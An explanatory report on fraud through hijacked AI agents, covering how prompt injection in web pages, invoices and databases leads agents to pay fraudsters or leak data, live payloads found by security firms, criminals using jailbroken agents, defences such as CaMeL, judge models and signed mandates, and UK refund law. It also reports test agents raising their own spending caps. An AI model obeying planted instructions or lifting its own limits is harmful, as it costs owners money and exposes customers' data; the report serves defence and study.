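A fraudster on the phone can deceive one person at a time, but one who hides instructions in a web page can reach every agent that opens it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out in *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) that one malicious page can influence many users' systems, and that the damage grows with what those systems are allowed to do.

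Many agents also run on the same few models, so a story that fools one may fool many others. Products from different companies can also share a weakness. Constantin attributes the four attacks that research teams demonstrated in July 2026 to the same flaw, although each team used a different method.

Agents also work at all hours. If an agent pays bills overnight, a thief may be able to steal money through it until the owner checks the account in the morning.

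A hijacked agent can also pass the attack on by emailing the attacker's text to its owner's contacts or leaving it in a shared file. In the Columbia University trials, the hijacked agent emailed a contact every time. Whether the attack keeps spreading depends on how many new agents each hijacked one takes over on average.

Suppose each hijacked mail agent sends the malicious message to 100 contacts. If 10 of them have a mail agent and 1% of those agents obey the message, each hijacked agent hijacks an average of 0.1 more, and the attack dies out after adding about 11% to the original number. If 60 contacts have a mail agent and 5% of those agents obey, each hijacked agent hijacks an average of three more. The number of newly hijacked agents then triples at every step until somebody blocks the message or there are too few new agents left to reach. These figures are invented, and none of the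 live attacks described below spread this way.

### What one page could earn

A similar made-up example shows how much an attacker could take from a single web page. The expected amount is:

agents that read the page × share that can pay × share of those that obey × average loss

If 50,000 agents read the page, 2% of them can make payments, 1% of those obey, and the average loss is £400, the attacker takes £4,000 from ten owners. If 40% can make payments, the attacker takes £80,000 from 200 owners with the same page.

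The share of agents that can make payments is hard to measure, but it is probably the factor changing fastest. Much of the access to money described earlier, including Meta's and Coinbase's, dates from 2026. In May, Amazon's cloud business launched a service that gives agents cryptocurrency wallets, and about five weeks later MetaMask began offering an agent wallet that works on ten blockchain networks, according to Belkin's *The risks related to AI Agent Wallets*.

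The number of agents reading web pages is also growing. John Lewis's figure for AI searches rose about eightfold in a year. If the number of agents in the example rose eightfold, to 400,000, the attacker would take £640,000.

Judging by tests of payment agents, the best models are obeying attackers less often, but owners who use cheaper models may not benefit. Spending limits reduce the average loss, provided the agent can't raise them.

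The attacker wouldn't keep all of this money. A bank could freeze a new account that received two hundred payments of £400, and card companies can reverse payments. The example is more realistic for cryptocurrency transfers, which are irreversible.

### Why the losses could arrive together

The 1% in this example could mean two very different things. In the first case, each of the 20,000 agents that can pay has its own independent 1% chance of obeying. About 200 obey, almost always between 160 and 240, so the attacker can expect roughly £64,000 to £96,000.

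In the second case, the agents share a model, and one wording in 100 works on all of them. An attacker then earns nothing from 99 of the wordings and £8 million from the other. The average is still £80,000 per wording, but a bank or insurer could see no losses for months and then 20,000 in one day.

A shared flaw also helps the attacker, who can test wordings on a private copy of the agent and publish only one that works. If agents failed independently of one another, this testing would be useless because every wording would work equally well. Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases. They use different models, instructions and tools, and the same model can respond differently to the same text.

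### What scans of the web have found

To see what attackers were already doing, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. It looked for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI", had its Gemini model classify the results, and then had people check them. Most of the initial matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and articles about prompt injection.

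Many of the instructions meant for AI systems were pranks or attempts to promote a business in AI answers. One sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A small number were attempts to steal data, and several were commands to delete all the files on the user's computer, though Google thought these commands were unlikely to work. Google saw few of the advanced attacks that security researchers had published in 2025, which suggests that criminals hadn't yet adopted them on a large scale.

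The number of pages in the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would triple in a year, but three months is a short period. Google also didn't publish the page counts, and a 32% rise from a few dozen pages would matter much less than one from many thousands.

These scans miss some attacks. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and no scan of public web pages covers email, which the fraudster in the £900 invoice example used. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), an academic study that also relied mainly on Common Crawl, calls its results a lower bound. It notes that a website can show malicious instructions only to particular AI agents and a normal page to everyone else, including Common Crawl's crawler. The study also couldn't detect instructions inside images, which an agent that works from screenshots would read.

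But a planted instruction does no harm unless an agent obeys it. The same study tested whether the text it found could change a model's summary of a page, which is much easier than getting an agent to spend money. Hidden text isn't always hostile, either. Some software projects use it to coordinate their own agents, and *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examines this practice on GitHub alongside attacks. So the 15,387 instructions that researchers confirmed in web data may not all be attempted thefts.

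### Web pages that ask agents for money

Some live web pages try to make agents spend money. Unit 42 found one that contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Another advertised running shoes for $45 and presented buying them as an urgent test that the agent had to pass. Others tried to get agents to make a donation or buy a subscription.

Unit 42 catalogued 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing such instructions. Its most elaborate example was a scam page for "military glasses" with 24 injection attempts, meant to get the page approved by AI systems that check advertisements for fraud. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a real ad-checking system.

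Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively using prompt injection as a weapon, while Google describes mostly experiments and pranks. They disagree less than it seems, because Unit 42 graded attacks by what the attacker wanted, since it could rarely see whether they succeeded. A clumsy request for $5,000 therefore counts as a severe attack even if every agent ignores it. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, also sells protection against these attacks, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise them.

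Another security company, Forcepoint, found ten live examples in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. One gave agents step-by-step instructions for a complete PayPal transaction. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes another that seemed to be a test, possibly to find out which AI systems were vulnerable before a more harmful attack.

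Forcepoint also found the same templates on several websites, which suggests that attackers share tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Google saw a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. However, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that by August criminals were developing tools for injection attacks on agents.

One campaign that the security company Zscaler described in July looks more like a business. The attackers made a web page that resembled the documentation for a Python software library and pushed it up the search results. They used hidden text to tell coding agents that fixing an error required a $3 licence key, and to explain how to pay for it in cryptocurrency. The key was worthless, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The attackers also used the page to try to cheat human programmers.

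The low price probably helps the attackers. A $3 payment would fit within most spending limits, and an owner who noticed it might not bother to report it. But the attackers would need more than 3,300 such payments to make $10,000.

Zscaler also gave an agent a web browser and cryptocurrency payment tools in an isolated environment, and ran it with 26 different models. According to SC Media, the agent paid when running on four of them: two Llama models from Meta, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is 15% of the models, but the share of agents at risk depends on how many owners use those four. This is closer to the shared-flaw case above than to thousands of agents each taking an independent chance. The test shows that the trap could work, but not how many real agents paid.

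### The payment thefts in India

On 20 November 2026, CERT-In's *Advisories*, from India's computer emergency response team, described what seemed to be a much bigger problem. It reported that attackers had made unauthorised payments through companies that handle government-linked payments or pay vendors and partners. The attackers changed the business records or approval arrangements that determine who gets paid, and the companies' normal payment systems then sent the money.

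CERT-In's account of these incidents doesn't mention a victim's own AI agent. The advisory also describes attacks by criminals' AI agents, but as a separate finding from other investigations. The headline of The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) links those attacks to these incidents more closely than the advisory does.

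The link does have some basis. The Hacker News also quotes an earlier CERT-In advisory about a financially motivated campaign against Indian organisations, in which the attackers used AI tools to cut the time between break-in and final damage from days to a few hours. So AI agents were involved in attacks on Indian firms, but they were the attackers' own.

CERT-In didn't publish the amount stolen. Another Indian agency, the Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, referred to "multi-crore" transactions, meaning tens of millions of rupees, in attacks on banks and other financial firms.

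The method would work just as well against a firm that uses a payment agent. If a thief changes a supplier's bank details in the firm's records, an agent that carefully follows those records will pay the thief, even if it is immune to prompt injection. CERT-In recommends verifying the records and the authority for a payment, as well as the payment request.

### How cheap an attacker's labour has become

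Criminals can use their own AI agents to attack other people's agents more cheaply, because an attacker who once needed a skilled hacker can now instruct a jailbroken agent instead.

In November 2026, a French-speaking criminal known as BabidiGhost typed 1,801 orders to a jailbroken AI agent over nine days, in misspelled French. The agent wrote the attack software and went after more than 50 targets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. According to Faisal (2026), in *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks*, the security company SOCRadar examined 14 of the targets and found that the agent had fully breached two, partly breached three, failed to breach four and only scouted the other five.

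An attacker known as BabidiGhost used a jailbroken AI agent to steal an insurer's customer database, although he couldn't find his own output files, according to ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026). The agent stopped when the company supplying its model cancelled the access key. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) later put the total at 1,093 hijacked servers in four weeks, all running Metabase, a data-analysis program.

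In another campaign that month, criminals' agents stole 737,793 card numbers from three payment processors, according to SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026). About 185,000 of the numbers came with security codes, but SOCRadar didn't test whether the cards still worked. Scanning 26 companies for weaknesses cost the criminals $230.03 in model fees, Ubergizmo's *Single-Prompt Cyberattack* (2026) reports. That excludes the cost of a second agent, which carried out the break-ins.

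Both campaigns relied on old weaknesses such as poor passwords and unpatched software, and most of the companies scanned in the second one were not breached. The campaigns matter for agent fraud mainly because they show that agents make attacks cheaper to run. Google expects injection attacks to grow partly because criminals can now automate their work with agents. Criminals could also use agents to write a different fake invoice for every small business in a directory, or to test thousands of wordings on a copy of a popular agent.

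### Did an AI agent lose Step Finance's $40 million?

The evidence points to an ordinary break-in at Step Finance, a cryptocurrency platform, but Belkin writes that it lost $40 million to an "AI agent treasury exploit". If Belkin is right, this would be by far the largest theft through an agent.

Step Finance said that about $40 million left its treasury on 31 January 2026 because attackers had compromised its executives' devices. Its statement, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *$40 million worth of crypto stolen from Step Finance* (2026), doesn't mention an AI agent. The security firm Halborn puts the loss at about $30 million and describes an attack on private keys (the secret codes that authorise cryptocurrency transfers) and the systems that use them. It suggests that storing the keys offline might have prevented the theft.

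The company may well have used AI agents, but a thief with the private keys doesn't need to trick one. Belkin, who runs a marketing agency, offers no evidence for the agent explanation. He also attributes losses of about $600 million at two other cryptocurrency projects, Kelp DAO and Drift Protocol, to "related failures" without explaining what an agent did. These losses don't belong in a total for agent fraud unless better evidence appears.

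### Known losses compared with other fraud

Without Step Finance, the known thefts are tiny by comparison. The AIXBT and Grok thefts totaled about $280,000, and most of the Grok money later came back. Belkin also reports an earlier theft of $330,000 from the same Grok wallet, which would more than double the total, but his treatment of Step Finance is a reason to treat that figure cautiously.

Other well-known cases are poor evidence of theft. According to Solana Compass' *When an AI Agent Gives Away $250,000 in Crypto*, an agent called Freysa gave away about $47,000 in November 2024, but this was a game in which 195 people made 482 attempts to talk it into paying. The same article reports that the stranger who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold them for around $40,000, though the operator had valued them at $450,000. It attributes the transfer to confusion over decimal places and a crash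 that wiped the agent's record of the conversation.

Payment fraud costs more than £1 billion a year in the UK alone. The AIXBT and Grok thefts, which happened over 14 months and had no particular connection to the UK, together come to well under a thousandth of that. They are also negligible compared with total cryptocurrency theft, which was $17 billion in 2025 according to an estimate cited by Tom's Hardware. In January 2026, one person reportedly lost $284 million to a scammer, about a thousand times as much as both agent thefts combined.

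Fraud statistics can't yet show how quickly agent fraud is growing. RUSI cites a 370% rise in reports to the UK's national fraud agency that identified AI as enabling the fraud. That figure counts reports, not money lost, and covers any use of AI by fraudsters, including fake identities and more convincing scam messages. It doesn't show how many cases involved hijacking a victim's agent.

The known total is probably too low, though nobody knows by how much. An owner may overlook a $3 charge, and the bank may see nothing unusual. The total also excludes data losses, although the Instagram and Drift attacks affected far more people.

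The current total is also a poor guide to the worst case. A single web page that took £400 from each of 25,000 owners would cause losses of £10 million, or about 1% of a year's UK payment fraud. If 40% of agents can make payments and 1% of those follow the page's instructions, 6.25 million agents would have to read the page to cause that loss. If the attacker finds a wording that works on every agent that can pay, 62,500 would be enough.

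## What stops a hijacked agent before money or data leaves?

If an owner's bank refuses to pay unknown accounts, an attacker can't get money sent to one, even with wording that fools every agent. A limit like this works however the model behaves, so it is more dependable than a protection that relies on the model resisting an attack or the owner noticing one, but it also reduces what the agent can do.

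### Limits the agent can't change

The strictest option is to let an agent read an account but not act on it. Finom, a European online bank, connects business accounts to Claude and ChatGPT this way, according to Disrupts' *Finom connects business banking to Claude and ChatGPT via MCP*. A hijacked agent can't make payments from such an account, but it can still leak what it reads if it has a way to send information out. The drawback is that the owner has to make every payment.

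A slightly looser arrangement lets the agent prepare a transaction for a person or another program to sign. Scalable Capital handles trades this way. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, places this arrangement between read-only analysis and agents that carry out transactions themselves.

An agent that pays bills needs more freedom, and a list of approved payees is probably the best limit for it. The bank or the payment software stores each supplier's account details and blocks payments to any other account. This fails if the agent can edit the list or if a thief gets into it, which is roughly how attackers got paid in the Indian thefts. The list is also of little use for a shopping agent, which often has to buy from sellers its owner has never used.

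A spending cap works with unfamiliar sellers, but it only limits the loss. If the microbusiness in the £900 example added a weekly cap of £2,000 to its limit on each invoice, a thief could get only two such payments a week. The agent must also not be able to raise the cap, which nine of ten models did in the test by Breckenridge and colleagues. Cryptocurrency owners have no bank to enforce a cap, but the wallet can. Algithami describes standards such as ERC-4337, which separate the right to make a transaction from possession of the wallet's key and let the wallet apply its own rules.

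Delaying payments gives the owner time to notice a theft. If the bank holds the first payment to any new account for a day, an owner who checks in the morning can cancel a fraudulent payment made overnight. Delays are most useful for cryptocurrency and other irreversible payments. They are a nuisance for urgent purchases and don't help if the owner never checks.

Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with a stolen one. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) proposes giving each agent a token that covers only its current subtask and soon expires. Under the IETF's draft standard *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), the agent also signs every request with a private key, so a stolen token is useless by itself. The thieves who took Drift's tokens would then have needed the matching keys too, though they might have found them during their months in Salesloft's systems.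 Neither measure helps against a hijacked agent, because it already has a valid token and the right key.

Owners can easily mistake a rule in the agent's instructions for one of these limits. Ge examined OpenClaw's code in March 2026 and found that it kept its rules of behaviour in a text file, which the software added to the model's prompt. An injection can make the model ignore a rule like that. OpenClaw also offered isolation enforced by the operating system, which injected text can't override, but the owner had to switch it on.

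### How CaMeL keeps strangers' text out of the plan

Fixed limits suit an agent with one narrow job. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a design for agents with more varied work. It lets an agent use text from strangers without letting that text decide what the agent does. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to split an agent between two models. If the owner asked a CaMeL agent to pay this month's invoices, it would work like this:

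1. A "privileged" model reads the owner's request but none of the invoices. It writes a short program that opens each invoice, finds the account number and amount, and pays.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and operates the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from an invoice, the interpreter gives the invoice to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an account number.
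4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the values and their labels against a set of rules, then allows or refuses the action.

If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, the list isn't sent. The quarantined model that reads the invoice can't send email, and the instruction never reaches the privileged model.

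A hidden instruction to use new bank details is harder to stop. The quarantined model may return the fraudster's account number, and the program already includes a payment, so only the rules in the last step can prevent the theft. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a sample rule that fits this case:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

"AG" means "at every point in every possible run of the program", and a "tainted" value is one that came from untrusted text. So the agent may send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount came from untrusted text. This would block payments to the fraudster, but also to every honest supplier who emails an invoice, because the amount on the invoice is tainted too. To make the rule workable, the owner could take account numbers from a verified supplier list and amounts from purchase orders, or allow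 tainted amounts below a cap.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defences on AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks and attacks, with a comparatively modest drop in the number of tasks the agent completed. But CaMeL rules out some jobs by design, which the benchmark average doesn't show. For instance, an owner can't tell the agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's email, because the privileged model would have to read the email to plan the work. Untrusted text can determine which of the planned steps the agent takes, but it can't add a new one.

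CaMeL also relies on the owner's request, the standing instructions and the output of some tools being safe. If a thief had changed the supplier's bank details in a database that the owner marked as trusted, the payment would pass every check. A malicious router could presumably do more damage, since it could rewrite the privileged model's program before it reaches the interpreter.

### CaMeL's successors

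Firms often divide work among several agents, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each one with CaMeL doesn't protect the group. They asked a main agent to send a summary of job applicants over Slack, a workplace chat service. The main agent got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. One entry in the database contained an instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside address.

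The first two agents correctly treated the entry as untrusted data. But the main agent put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which took the whole request to be from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added an email to the outside address. The researchers call this "boundary laundering". They prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any such hierarchy of agents can fail this way if even one of its tools returns untrusted data.

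The researchers deliberately gave CaMeL no rules in this test. A rule limiting the email tool to approved recipients would have blocked the leak, even though the agent using it had been fooled.

Their own solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions between agents through one channel and untrusted values through another, so the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the values. In their tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Since ordinary CaMeL already stopped nearly all of these attacks, the extra protection matters mainly against an attacker who targets the handover between agents. Multi-CaMeL reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, but only modestly with the strongest models, so this loss may shrink as models improve.

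CaMeL checks its rules only when the agent is about to use a tool, so a long job can fail at the last step, after earlier steps have already taken effect. CaMeLoT instead checks the whole program before any of it runs. It maps every path the program could take, and a tool called a model checker searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If the checker finds one, the privileged model gets a description of that path and rewrites the program.

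This also allows rules about the order of actions. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a security team's agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer. A similar rule for an invoice agent could require someone to approve any new account before the first payment to it. The checker simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. It also leaves rules that depend on actual values, such as a price, for CaMeL to check during the run.

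### Trained resistance and filters

Owners who buy a finished agent usually can't rebuild it around CaMeL, so they depend on how well its model resists attacks. When training makes a model more resistant, the model loses little usefulness, as the Princeton researchers found when they tested training against false memories. But the resistance may not carry over to other kinds of attack, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found.

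Some defences change the prompt instead of the model, for example by repeating the owner's task after any untrusted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that these methods are easy to add to an existing agent but guarantee nothing.

In Ge's design, a separate "judge" model compares each action the agent proposes with the task the owner set, and blocks the action if the two don't match. Ge tested five language models as judges on 1,081 tool calls. They blocked 93.0% to 98.5% of the malicious calls that came from prompt injection or from false entries in the agent's reference material. Excluding judges that blocked too much, they caught 75% to 94% of the calls made by malicious skills. Running all the checks took about a second per call.

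False alarms are a bigger problem than these figures suggest, because most of an agent's calls are legitimate. Ge's two-model combination with the fewest false alarms blocked about 92% of attacks and at least 1.9% of legitimate calls. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 calls were attacks, it would block about 92 of them and 188 legitimate calls, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. If only ten were attacks, about 95% would be false. For the best single judge that can run on the owner's computers, Ge calculates that only 22.7% of alarms would be real when 1% of calls are attacks.

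The attackers in this test also knew nothing about the judge. The judge is itself a language model, so a real attacker could write text aimed at both models. Ge leaves that case to future work.

### Why owners approve bad requests

Many consumer agents, including Muse, make their owner the last check before they spend money. Muse's single-use card numbers stop a seller from charging the same number again, but they don't prevent a bad first purchase, so the owner has to spot it.

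Stopping a hijacked agent is often difficult because the bad request tends to look like something the owner wanted, as with the cryptocurrency transfer that went to the wrong account or the gift card hidden in a shopping basket's total. The hijacked agent may also be the one that writes the description of the purchase.

Repetition probably makes this worse. An owner who has approved 200 genuine requests has little reason to study the next one, and people learn to dismiss warnings from a filter that is wrong two times in three. Some owners stop requiring approval altogether, as in most of the coding sessions Liu and colleagues observed.

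Asking the owner fewer and better questions should help. The payment software could approve routine bills from known suppliers and ask the owner only when something important has changed, such as an account number. It should show the old number next to the new one, because few people remember a supplier's bank details. It also needs to send the question to a device the agent doesn't control, or the agent could answer it.

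The company on the other side of the transaction can also describe the action, which leaves the agent less room to misdescribe it. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software for Poppy in which a company proposes an action, such as a purchase, and the person approves one exact version of it. If the price or basket changes, the approval no longer matches the purchase.

### Google's signed mandates

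Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies a similar idea to the whole purchase. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user authorised. A private key generates a signature from the exact contents of the record, so any later change invalidates the signature.

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) describes three mandates for a purchase with the user present. The user first approves an Intent Mandate, which states what they want to buy. The shopping agent then asks a merchant's agent for products. Once the user has chosen one, the Cart Mandate records the item, price and delivery details for the user to review. Finally, the user signs a Payment Mandate, and the payment processor checks the signature before any money moves.

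Under the AP2 payment protocol, a merchant can't raise the price after the user signs, and an attacker can't change the recipient. But the user has to approve three records for one purchase, and the protection exists only where merchants and payment companies have adopted AP2. In early 2026, *SoK* described AP2 as a research proposal with no widely adopted reference implementation.

Signatures also can't fix a bad choice made before signing. Debi and colleagues built a working AP2 shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and repeatedly asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials with honest product descriptions, the agent never put an irrelevant product first. The researchers then hid an instruction in one product's description to always rank it first, and the agent did so in all ten trials, while every signature in the system remained valid. In six of those trials, the product clearly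 didn't match something the shopper had asked for, such as a brand.

The researchers counted a first-place ranking as a success, whether or not anyone would have bought the shoes. The shopper still had to approve the basket, and might have refused if they had asked for a different brand. A slightly worse pair of the right brand would be much harder to notice. If an agent shopped while its owner was asleep, no one would check the basket.

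In a second attack, a malicious user told the agent to ignore its limits and hand over other customers' details. The agent exposed another customer's data in two of ten trials and partly attempted to do so in three more. With so few trials, the true rate of exposure could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. This failure has less to do with mandates, because ordinary software could have refused to release any record that didn't belong to the logged-in user. Debi and colleagues also recommend checks on data access that run outside the model. The model they tested is old, so newer agents may resist both attacks better, but AP2 itself would not help them do so.

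### How an agent proves who it acts for

A shop or bank that deals with an agent needs to know which agent it is and what the customer has allowed it to do. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) proves the agent's identity, while Poppy covers whether and how far the customer has let the agent act on their account, according to poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026). A shop could therefore use both. Stripe and Shopify, which helped launch Poppy, were already using Visa's protocol, according to *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Mastercard is extending its own products for connecting shopping agents to payments, Agent Connect and Agent Suite, to merchants in the Middle East and Africa, according to Disrupts' *Mastercard brings agentic commerce infrastructure to EEMEA merchants*.

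Companies now either block an agent or let it log in with the customer's password and do anything the customer could. Under Poppy, which is meant to replace that choice, the customer signs in on the company's own page and chooses whether the agent may view the account, make changes or both, according to the Personal Agent Protocol website. The agent gets a short-lived token for each session, and the customer or the company can withdraw its access at any time. But a company can still let agents sign in with the customer's password, which exposes the password again.

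Limited permissions are the most useful safeguard for an owner. A hijacked agent that can only view flight bookings can leak a travel plan but can't cancel the trip.

Version 1.0 came out in mid-November 2026 with important parts missing. Park (2026), in *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, a Korean guide to the release, notes that signed approvals and payments tied to an approval are still listed as future work. So Poppy can now show that a customer let an agent change orders, but can't yet provide signed proof that they approved a particular payment. Sierra says all Shopify stores publish the file that tells agents how to use Poppy. But when Park checked three stores on 17 November, their files used version 0.4, which an agent built only for version 1.0 can't read.

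Companies can add their own checks in the meantime. Mercury, which provides banking services to businesses, lets customers' agents request transfers through Poppy but sends the money only after the request passes the account's approval policy. Mercury is therefore more open than the big American banks that block outside agents, but it still keeps the decision to send money outside the model.

### Which protections would have stopped the £900 invoice?

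The agent in this example is genuine and is allowed to pay an invoice of this size, so the clearest sign of fraud is the new account number.

| Protection | Would it stop the payment? | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Yes | The owner pays every bill |
| Approved payees with stored bank details | Yes | A supplier who changes banks has to wait for a check |
| £1,000 cap per payment | No | A cap on the weekly total would limit repeat thefts |
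| One-day hold on new accounts | Only if someone looks in time | Some honest payments arrive late |
| Short-lived or key-bound token | No | The agent's own token is valid |
| CaMeL without a rule on payees | Not if the plan takes the account number from the invoice | The false number fits the plan |
| CaMeL with a rule against untrusted payees | Yes | Someone has to write the rule and maintain a trusted list |
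| Trained model or filter | Perhaps | Depends on the wording of the attack |
| Owner's approval | Only if the owner notices the new account | Takes time and attention |
| Signed mandate | Not by itself | The signature can cover the wrong account |
| Visa's TAP or Poppy's identity check | No | The agent is who it claims to be |

For a small business, checking payments against stored bank details is the obvious choice because it requires no new AI system. When a supplier's account number changes, the software can hold the payment and ask the owner to phone the supplier. The owner should use a phone number from an earlier record, since a fraudster may have put a false one on the invoice. The extra work is one phone call whenever a supplier changes banks.

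The payee list wouldn't stop the agent from emailing the firm's customer records to a stranger if the same invoice contained instructions to do so. The owner would need a separate limit for that, such as giving the agent no tool for sending email.

### What logs and mandates can prove after a loss

If the money does leave, the owner will want to show that the agent was hijacked. The most useful evidence is the text the agent read just before it paid. Ge recommends logging every tool call with its inputs, its result, the time and the identity of the agent. This log would contain the invoice and its hidden instructions. An investigator could then rerun the agent with and without the instructions to see whether they caused the payment, much as UK AISI replayed the Mythos 5 incident.

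A log is weak evidence if the hijacked agent could have edited it. Ge found that OpenClaw kept its logs in an ordinary folder, where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete entries. The alternative is a store where the agent can add records but not remove them. Such a store also keeps a copy of everything the agent read, including customers' details, so it needs protection too.

Even a complete log can point to the wrong culprit. If a malicious router replaced the model's command, the log on the owner's computer would show the replacement as though the model had written it. Without a signed reply from the model company, the owner would have trouble proving that the command had been replaced.

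Algithami proposes another kind of evidence, a Policy Decision Record, which would let others verify how a system applied its rules to a transaction. For the £900 invoice, the record could show whether the payment software checked the account against the supplier list. That would help to establish whether the owner never set up a list or the software company's check didn't work.

A mandate proves only that a particular key signed a particular purchase and that nobody changed the record afterwards. It doesn't show that the owner read the screen, that the screen was accurate or that the agent chose the product honestly. After an attack like the one on the shoe shopper, the mandate would still be genuine, and the seller could present it as proof that the customer had agreed.

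Some sellers' terms already hold customers responsible for what their agents buy, even without a signature. Shop, Shopify's shopping app, tells customers that it processes these orders as though they had made them in person, and warns that an attempt to dispute such a purchase "might be unsuccessful".

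## Who bears the loss when an agent pays a fraudster?

A bank usually has to refund a payment its customer didn't authorise. When a hijacked agent pays a fraudster, the owner has authorised the agent to make payments but has not agreed to that one. Whether the owner gets a refund depends largely on whether the law treats the general permission as consent to the specific payment.

The bank may not have the information to decide who bears the loss. It may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the owner authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The owner's instructions are on the agent company's servers or the owner's computer.

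A British microbusiness has two possible ways to get the £900 invoice refunded, but neither is certain to work. An American business would probably bear the whole loss.

### Did the microbusiness consent?

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. RUSI points out that the payer can consent in advance, so the agent's owner doesn't have to approve every invoice. The bank and the payer can also agree in their contract how the payer gives consent. The bank can therefore argue that the microbusiness consented when it let the agent settle invoices below £1,000, and that the payment order arrived in the agreed way.

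The owner can reply that it agreed to pay its suppliers, not a fraudster who hid text in an email. This argument is much stronger if the owner had limited the agent to paying existing suppliers at verified bank details, because the fraudster's account was then clearly outside the agent's authority. If the agent could choose recipients, the owner has to argue that it didn't consent to choices influenced by a fraudster. RUSI finds the rules unclear on how much a customer consents to when setting up an agent.

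If an agent's owner denies authorising a payment, the Regulations require the bank to show that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. A record that someone used the right credentials isn't necessarily enough to prove consent.

If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer can lose up to £35 when a thief misuses a card or login, or the whole amount if the customer was grossly negligent with their credentials. Gross negligence means carelessness well beyond an ordinary mistake. A bank might argue that an owner who pasted a banking password into an agent's instructions was grossly negligent, but this would be harder to argue if the owner had connected the agent through a regulated payment service.

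Banks must also check a payer's identity with two independent proofs, such as a password and a phone, before most online payments. For a remote payment, the check has to be tied to the amount and the payee. If the bank should have required this check and didn't, an honest customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment. In the invoice example, the owner never saw the payment, so either the bank relied on an exemption or the agent completed the check itself. If the check was missing, the bank couldn't hold the owner liable for carelessness, but it would still be unclear whether the owner had consented to the payment.

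### Can a fraudster deceive a customer by deceiving software?

If the owner did consent, they may still get a refund under the UK's rules on authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster deceives the payer into sending money. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most victims of this fraud when the payment goes by bank transfer to another UK account. The scheme covers consumers, charities, and businesses with fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million, so the microbusiness qualifies. The sending and receiving banks each pay half of the refund.

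The scheme began with a limit of £85,000 per claim, and a bank may deduct up to £100, so the owner of the missing £900 would get back at least £800.

But the rules define this fraud as dishonest conduct used to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into paying the wrong person. RUSI notes that they don't specify what happens when the fraudster manipulates software. A payment by an agent could therefore fall outside both routes, the first because it counts as authorised and the second because the fraudster deceived software rather than a person.

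To show that the payment was authorised, the bank has to treat the agent's decision as the owner's. It would be odd if the bank then also won the argument that deceiving the agent didn't deceive the owner. The scheme already protects small companies, which a fraudster can deceive only by deceiving someone who acts for them, such as a bookkeeper.

The bank could answer that an agent, unlike a bookkeeper, isn't a person. English criminal law had a similar gap until Parliament passed the Fraud Act 2006, which covers false representations made to a device that responds without human involvement. That Act doesn't govern refunds, but it shows that lawmakers can fix the problem in a sentence. The financial regulators could probably do the same for the refund scheme, because the law behind it refers to payments made after "fraud or dishonesty" and doesn't require a human to have been deceived.

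A bank can also refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent in ignoring a specific warning. UK banks check whether the name entered for a new payee matches the name on the account, so a payment meant for a supplier may trigger a warning if the account belongs to a fraudster. If the agent received the warning and continued, the bank could argue that the customer ignored it, while the customer could argue that nobody showed it to them.

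The owner can take the dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, so it could order a refund without first settling whether software can be deceived.

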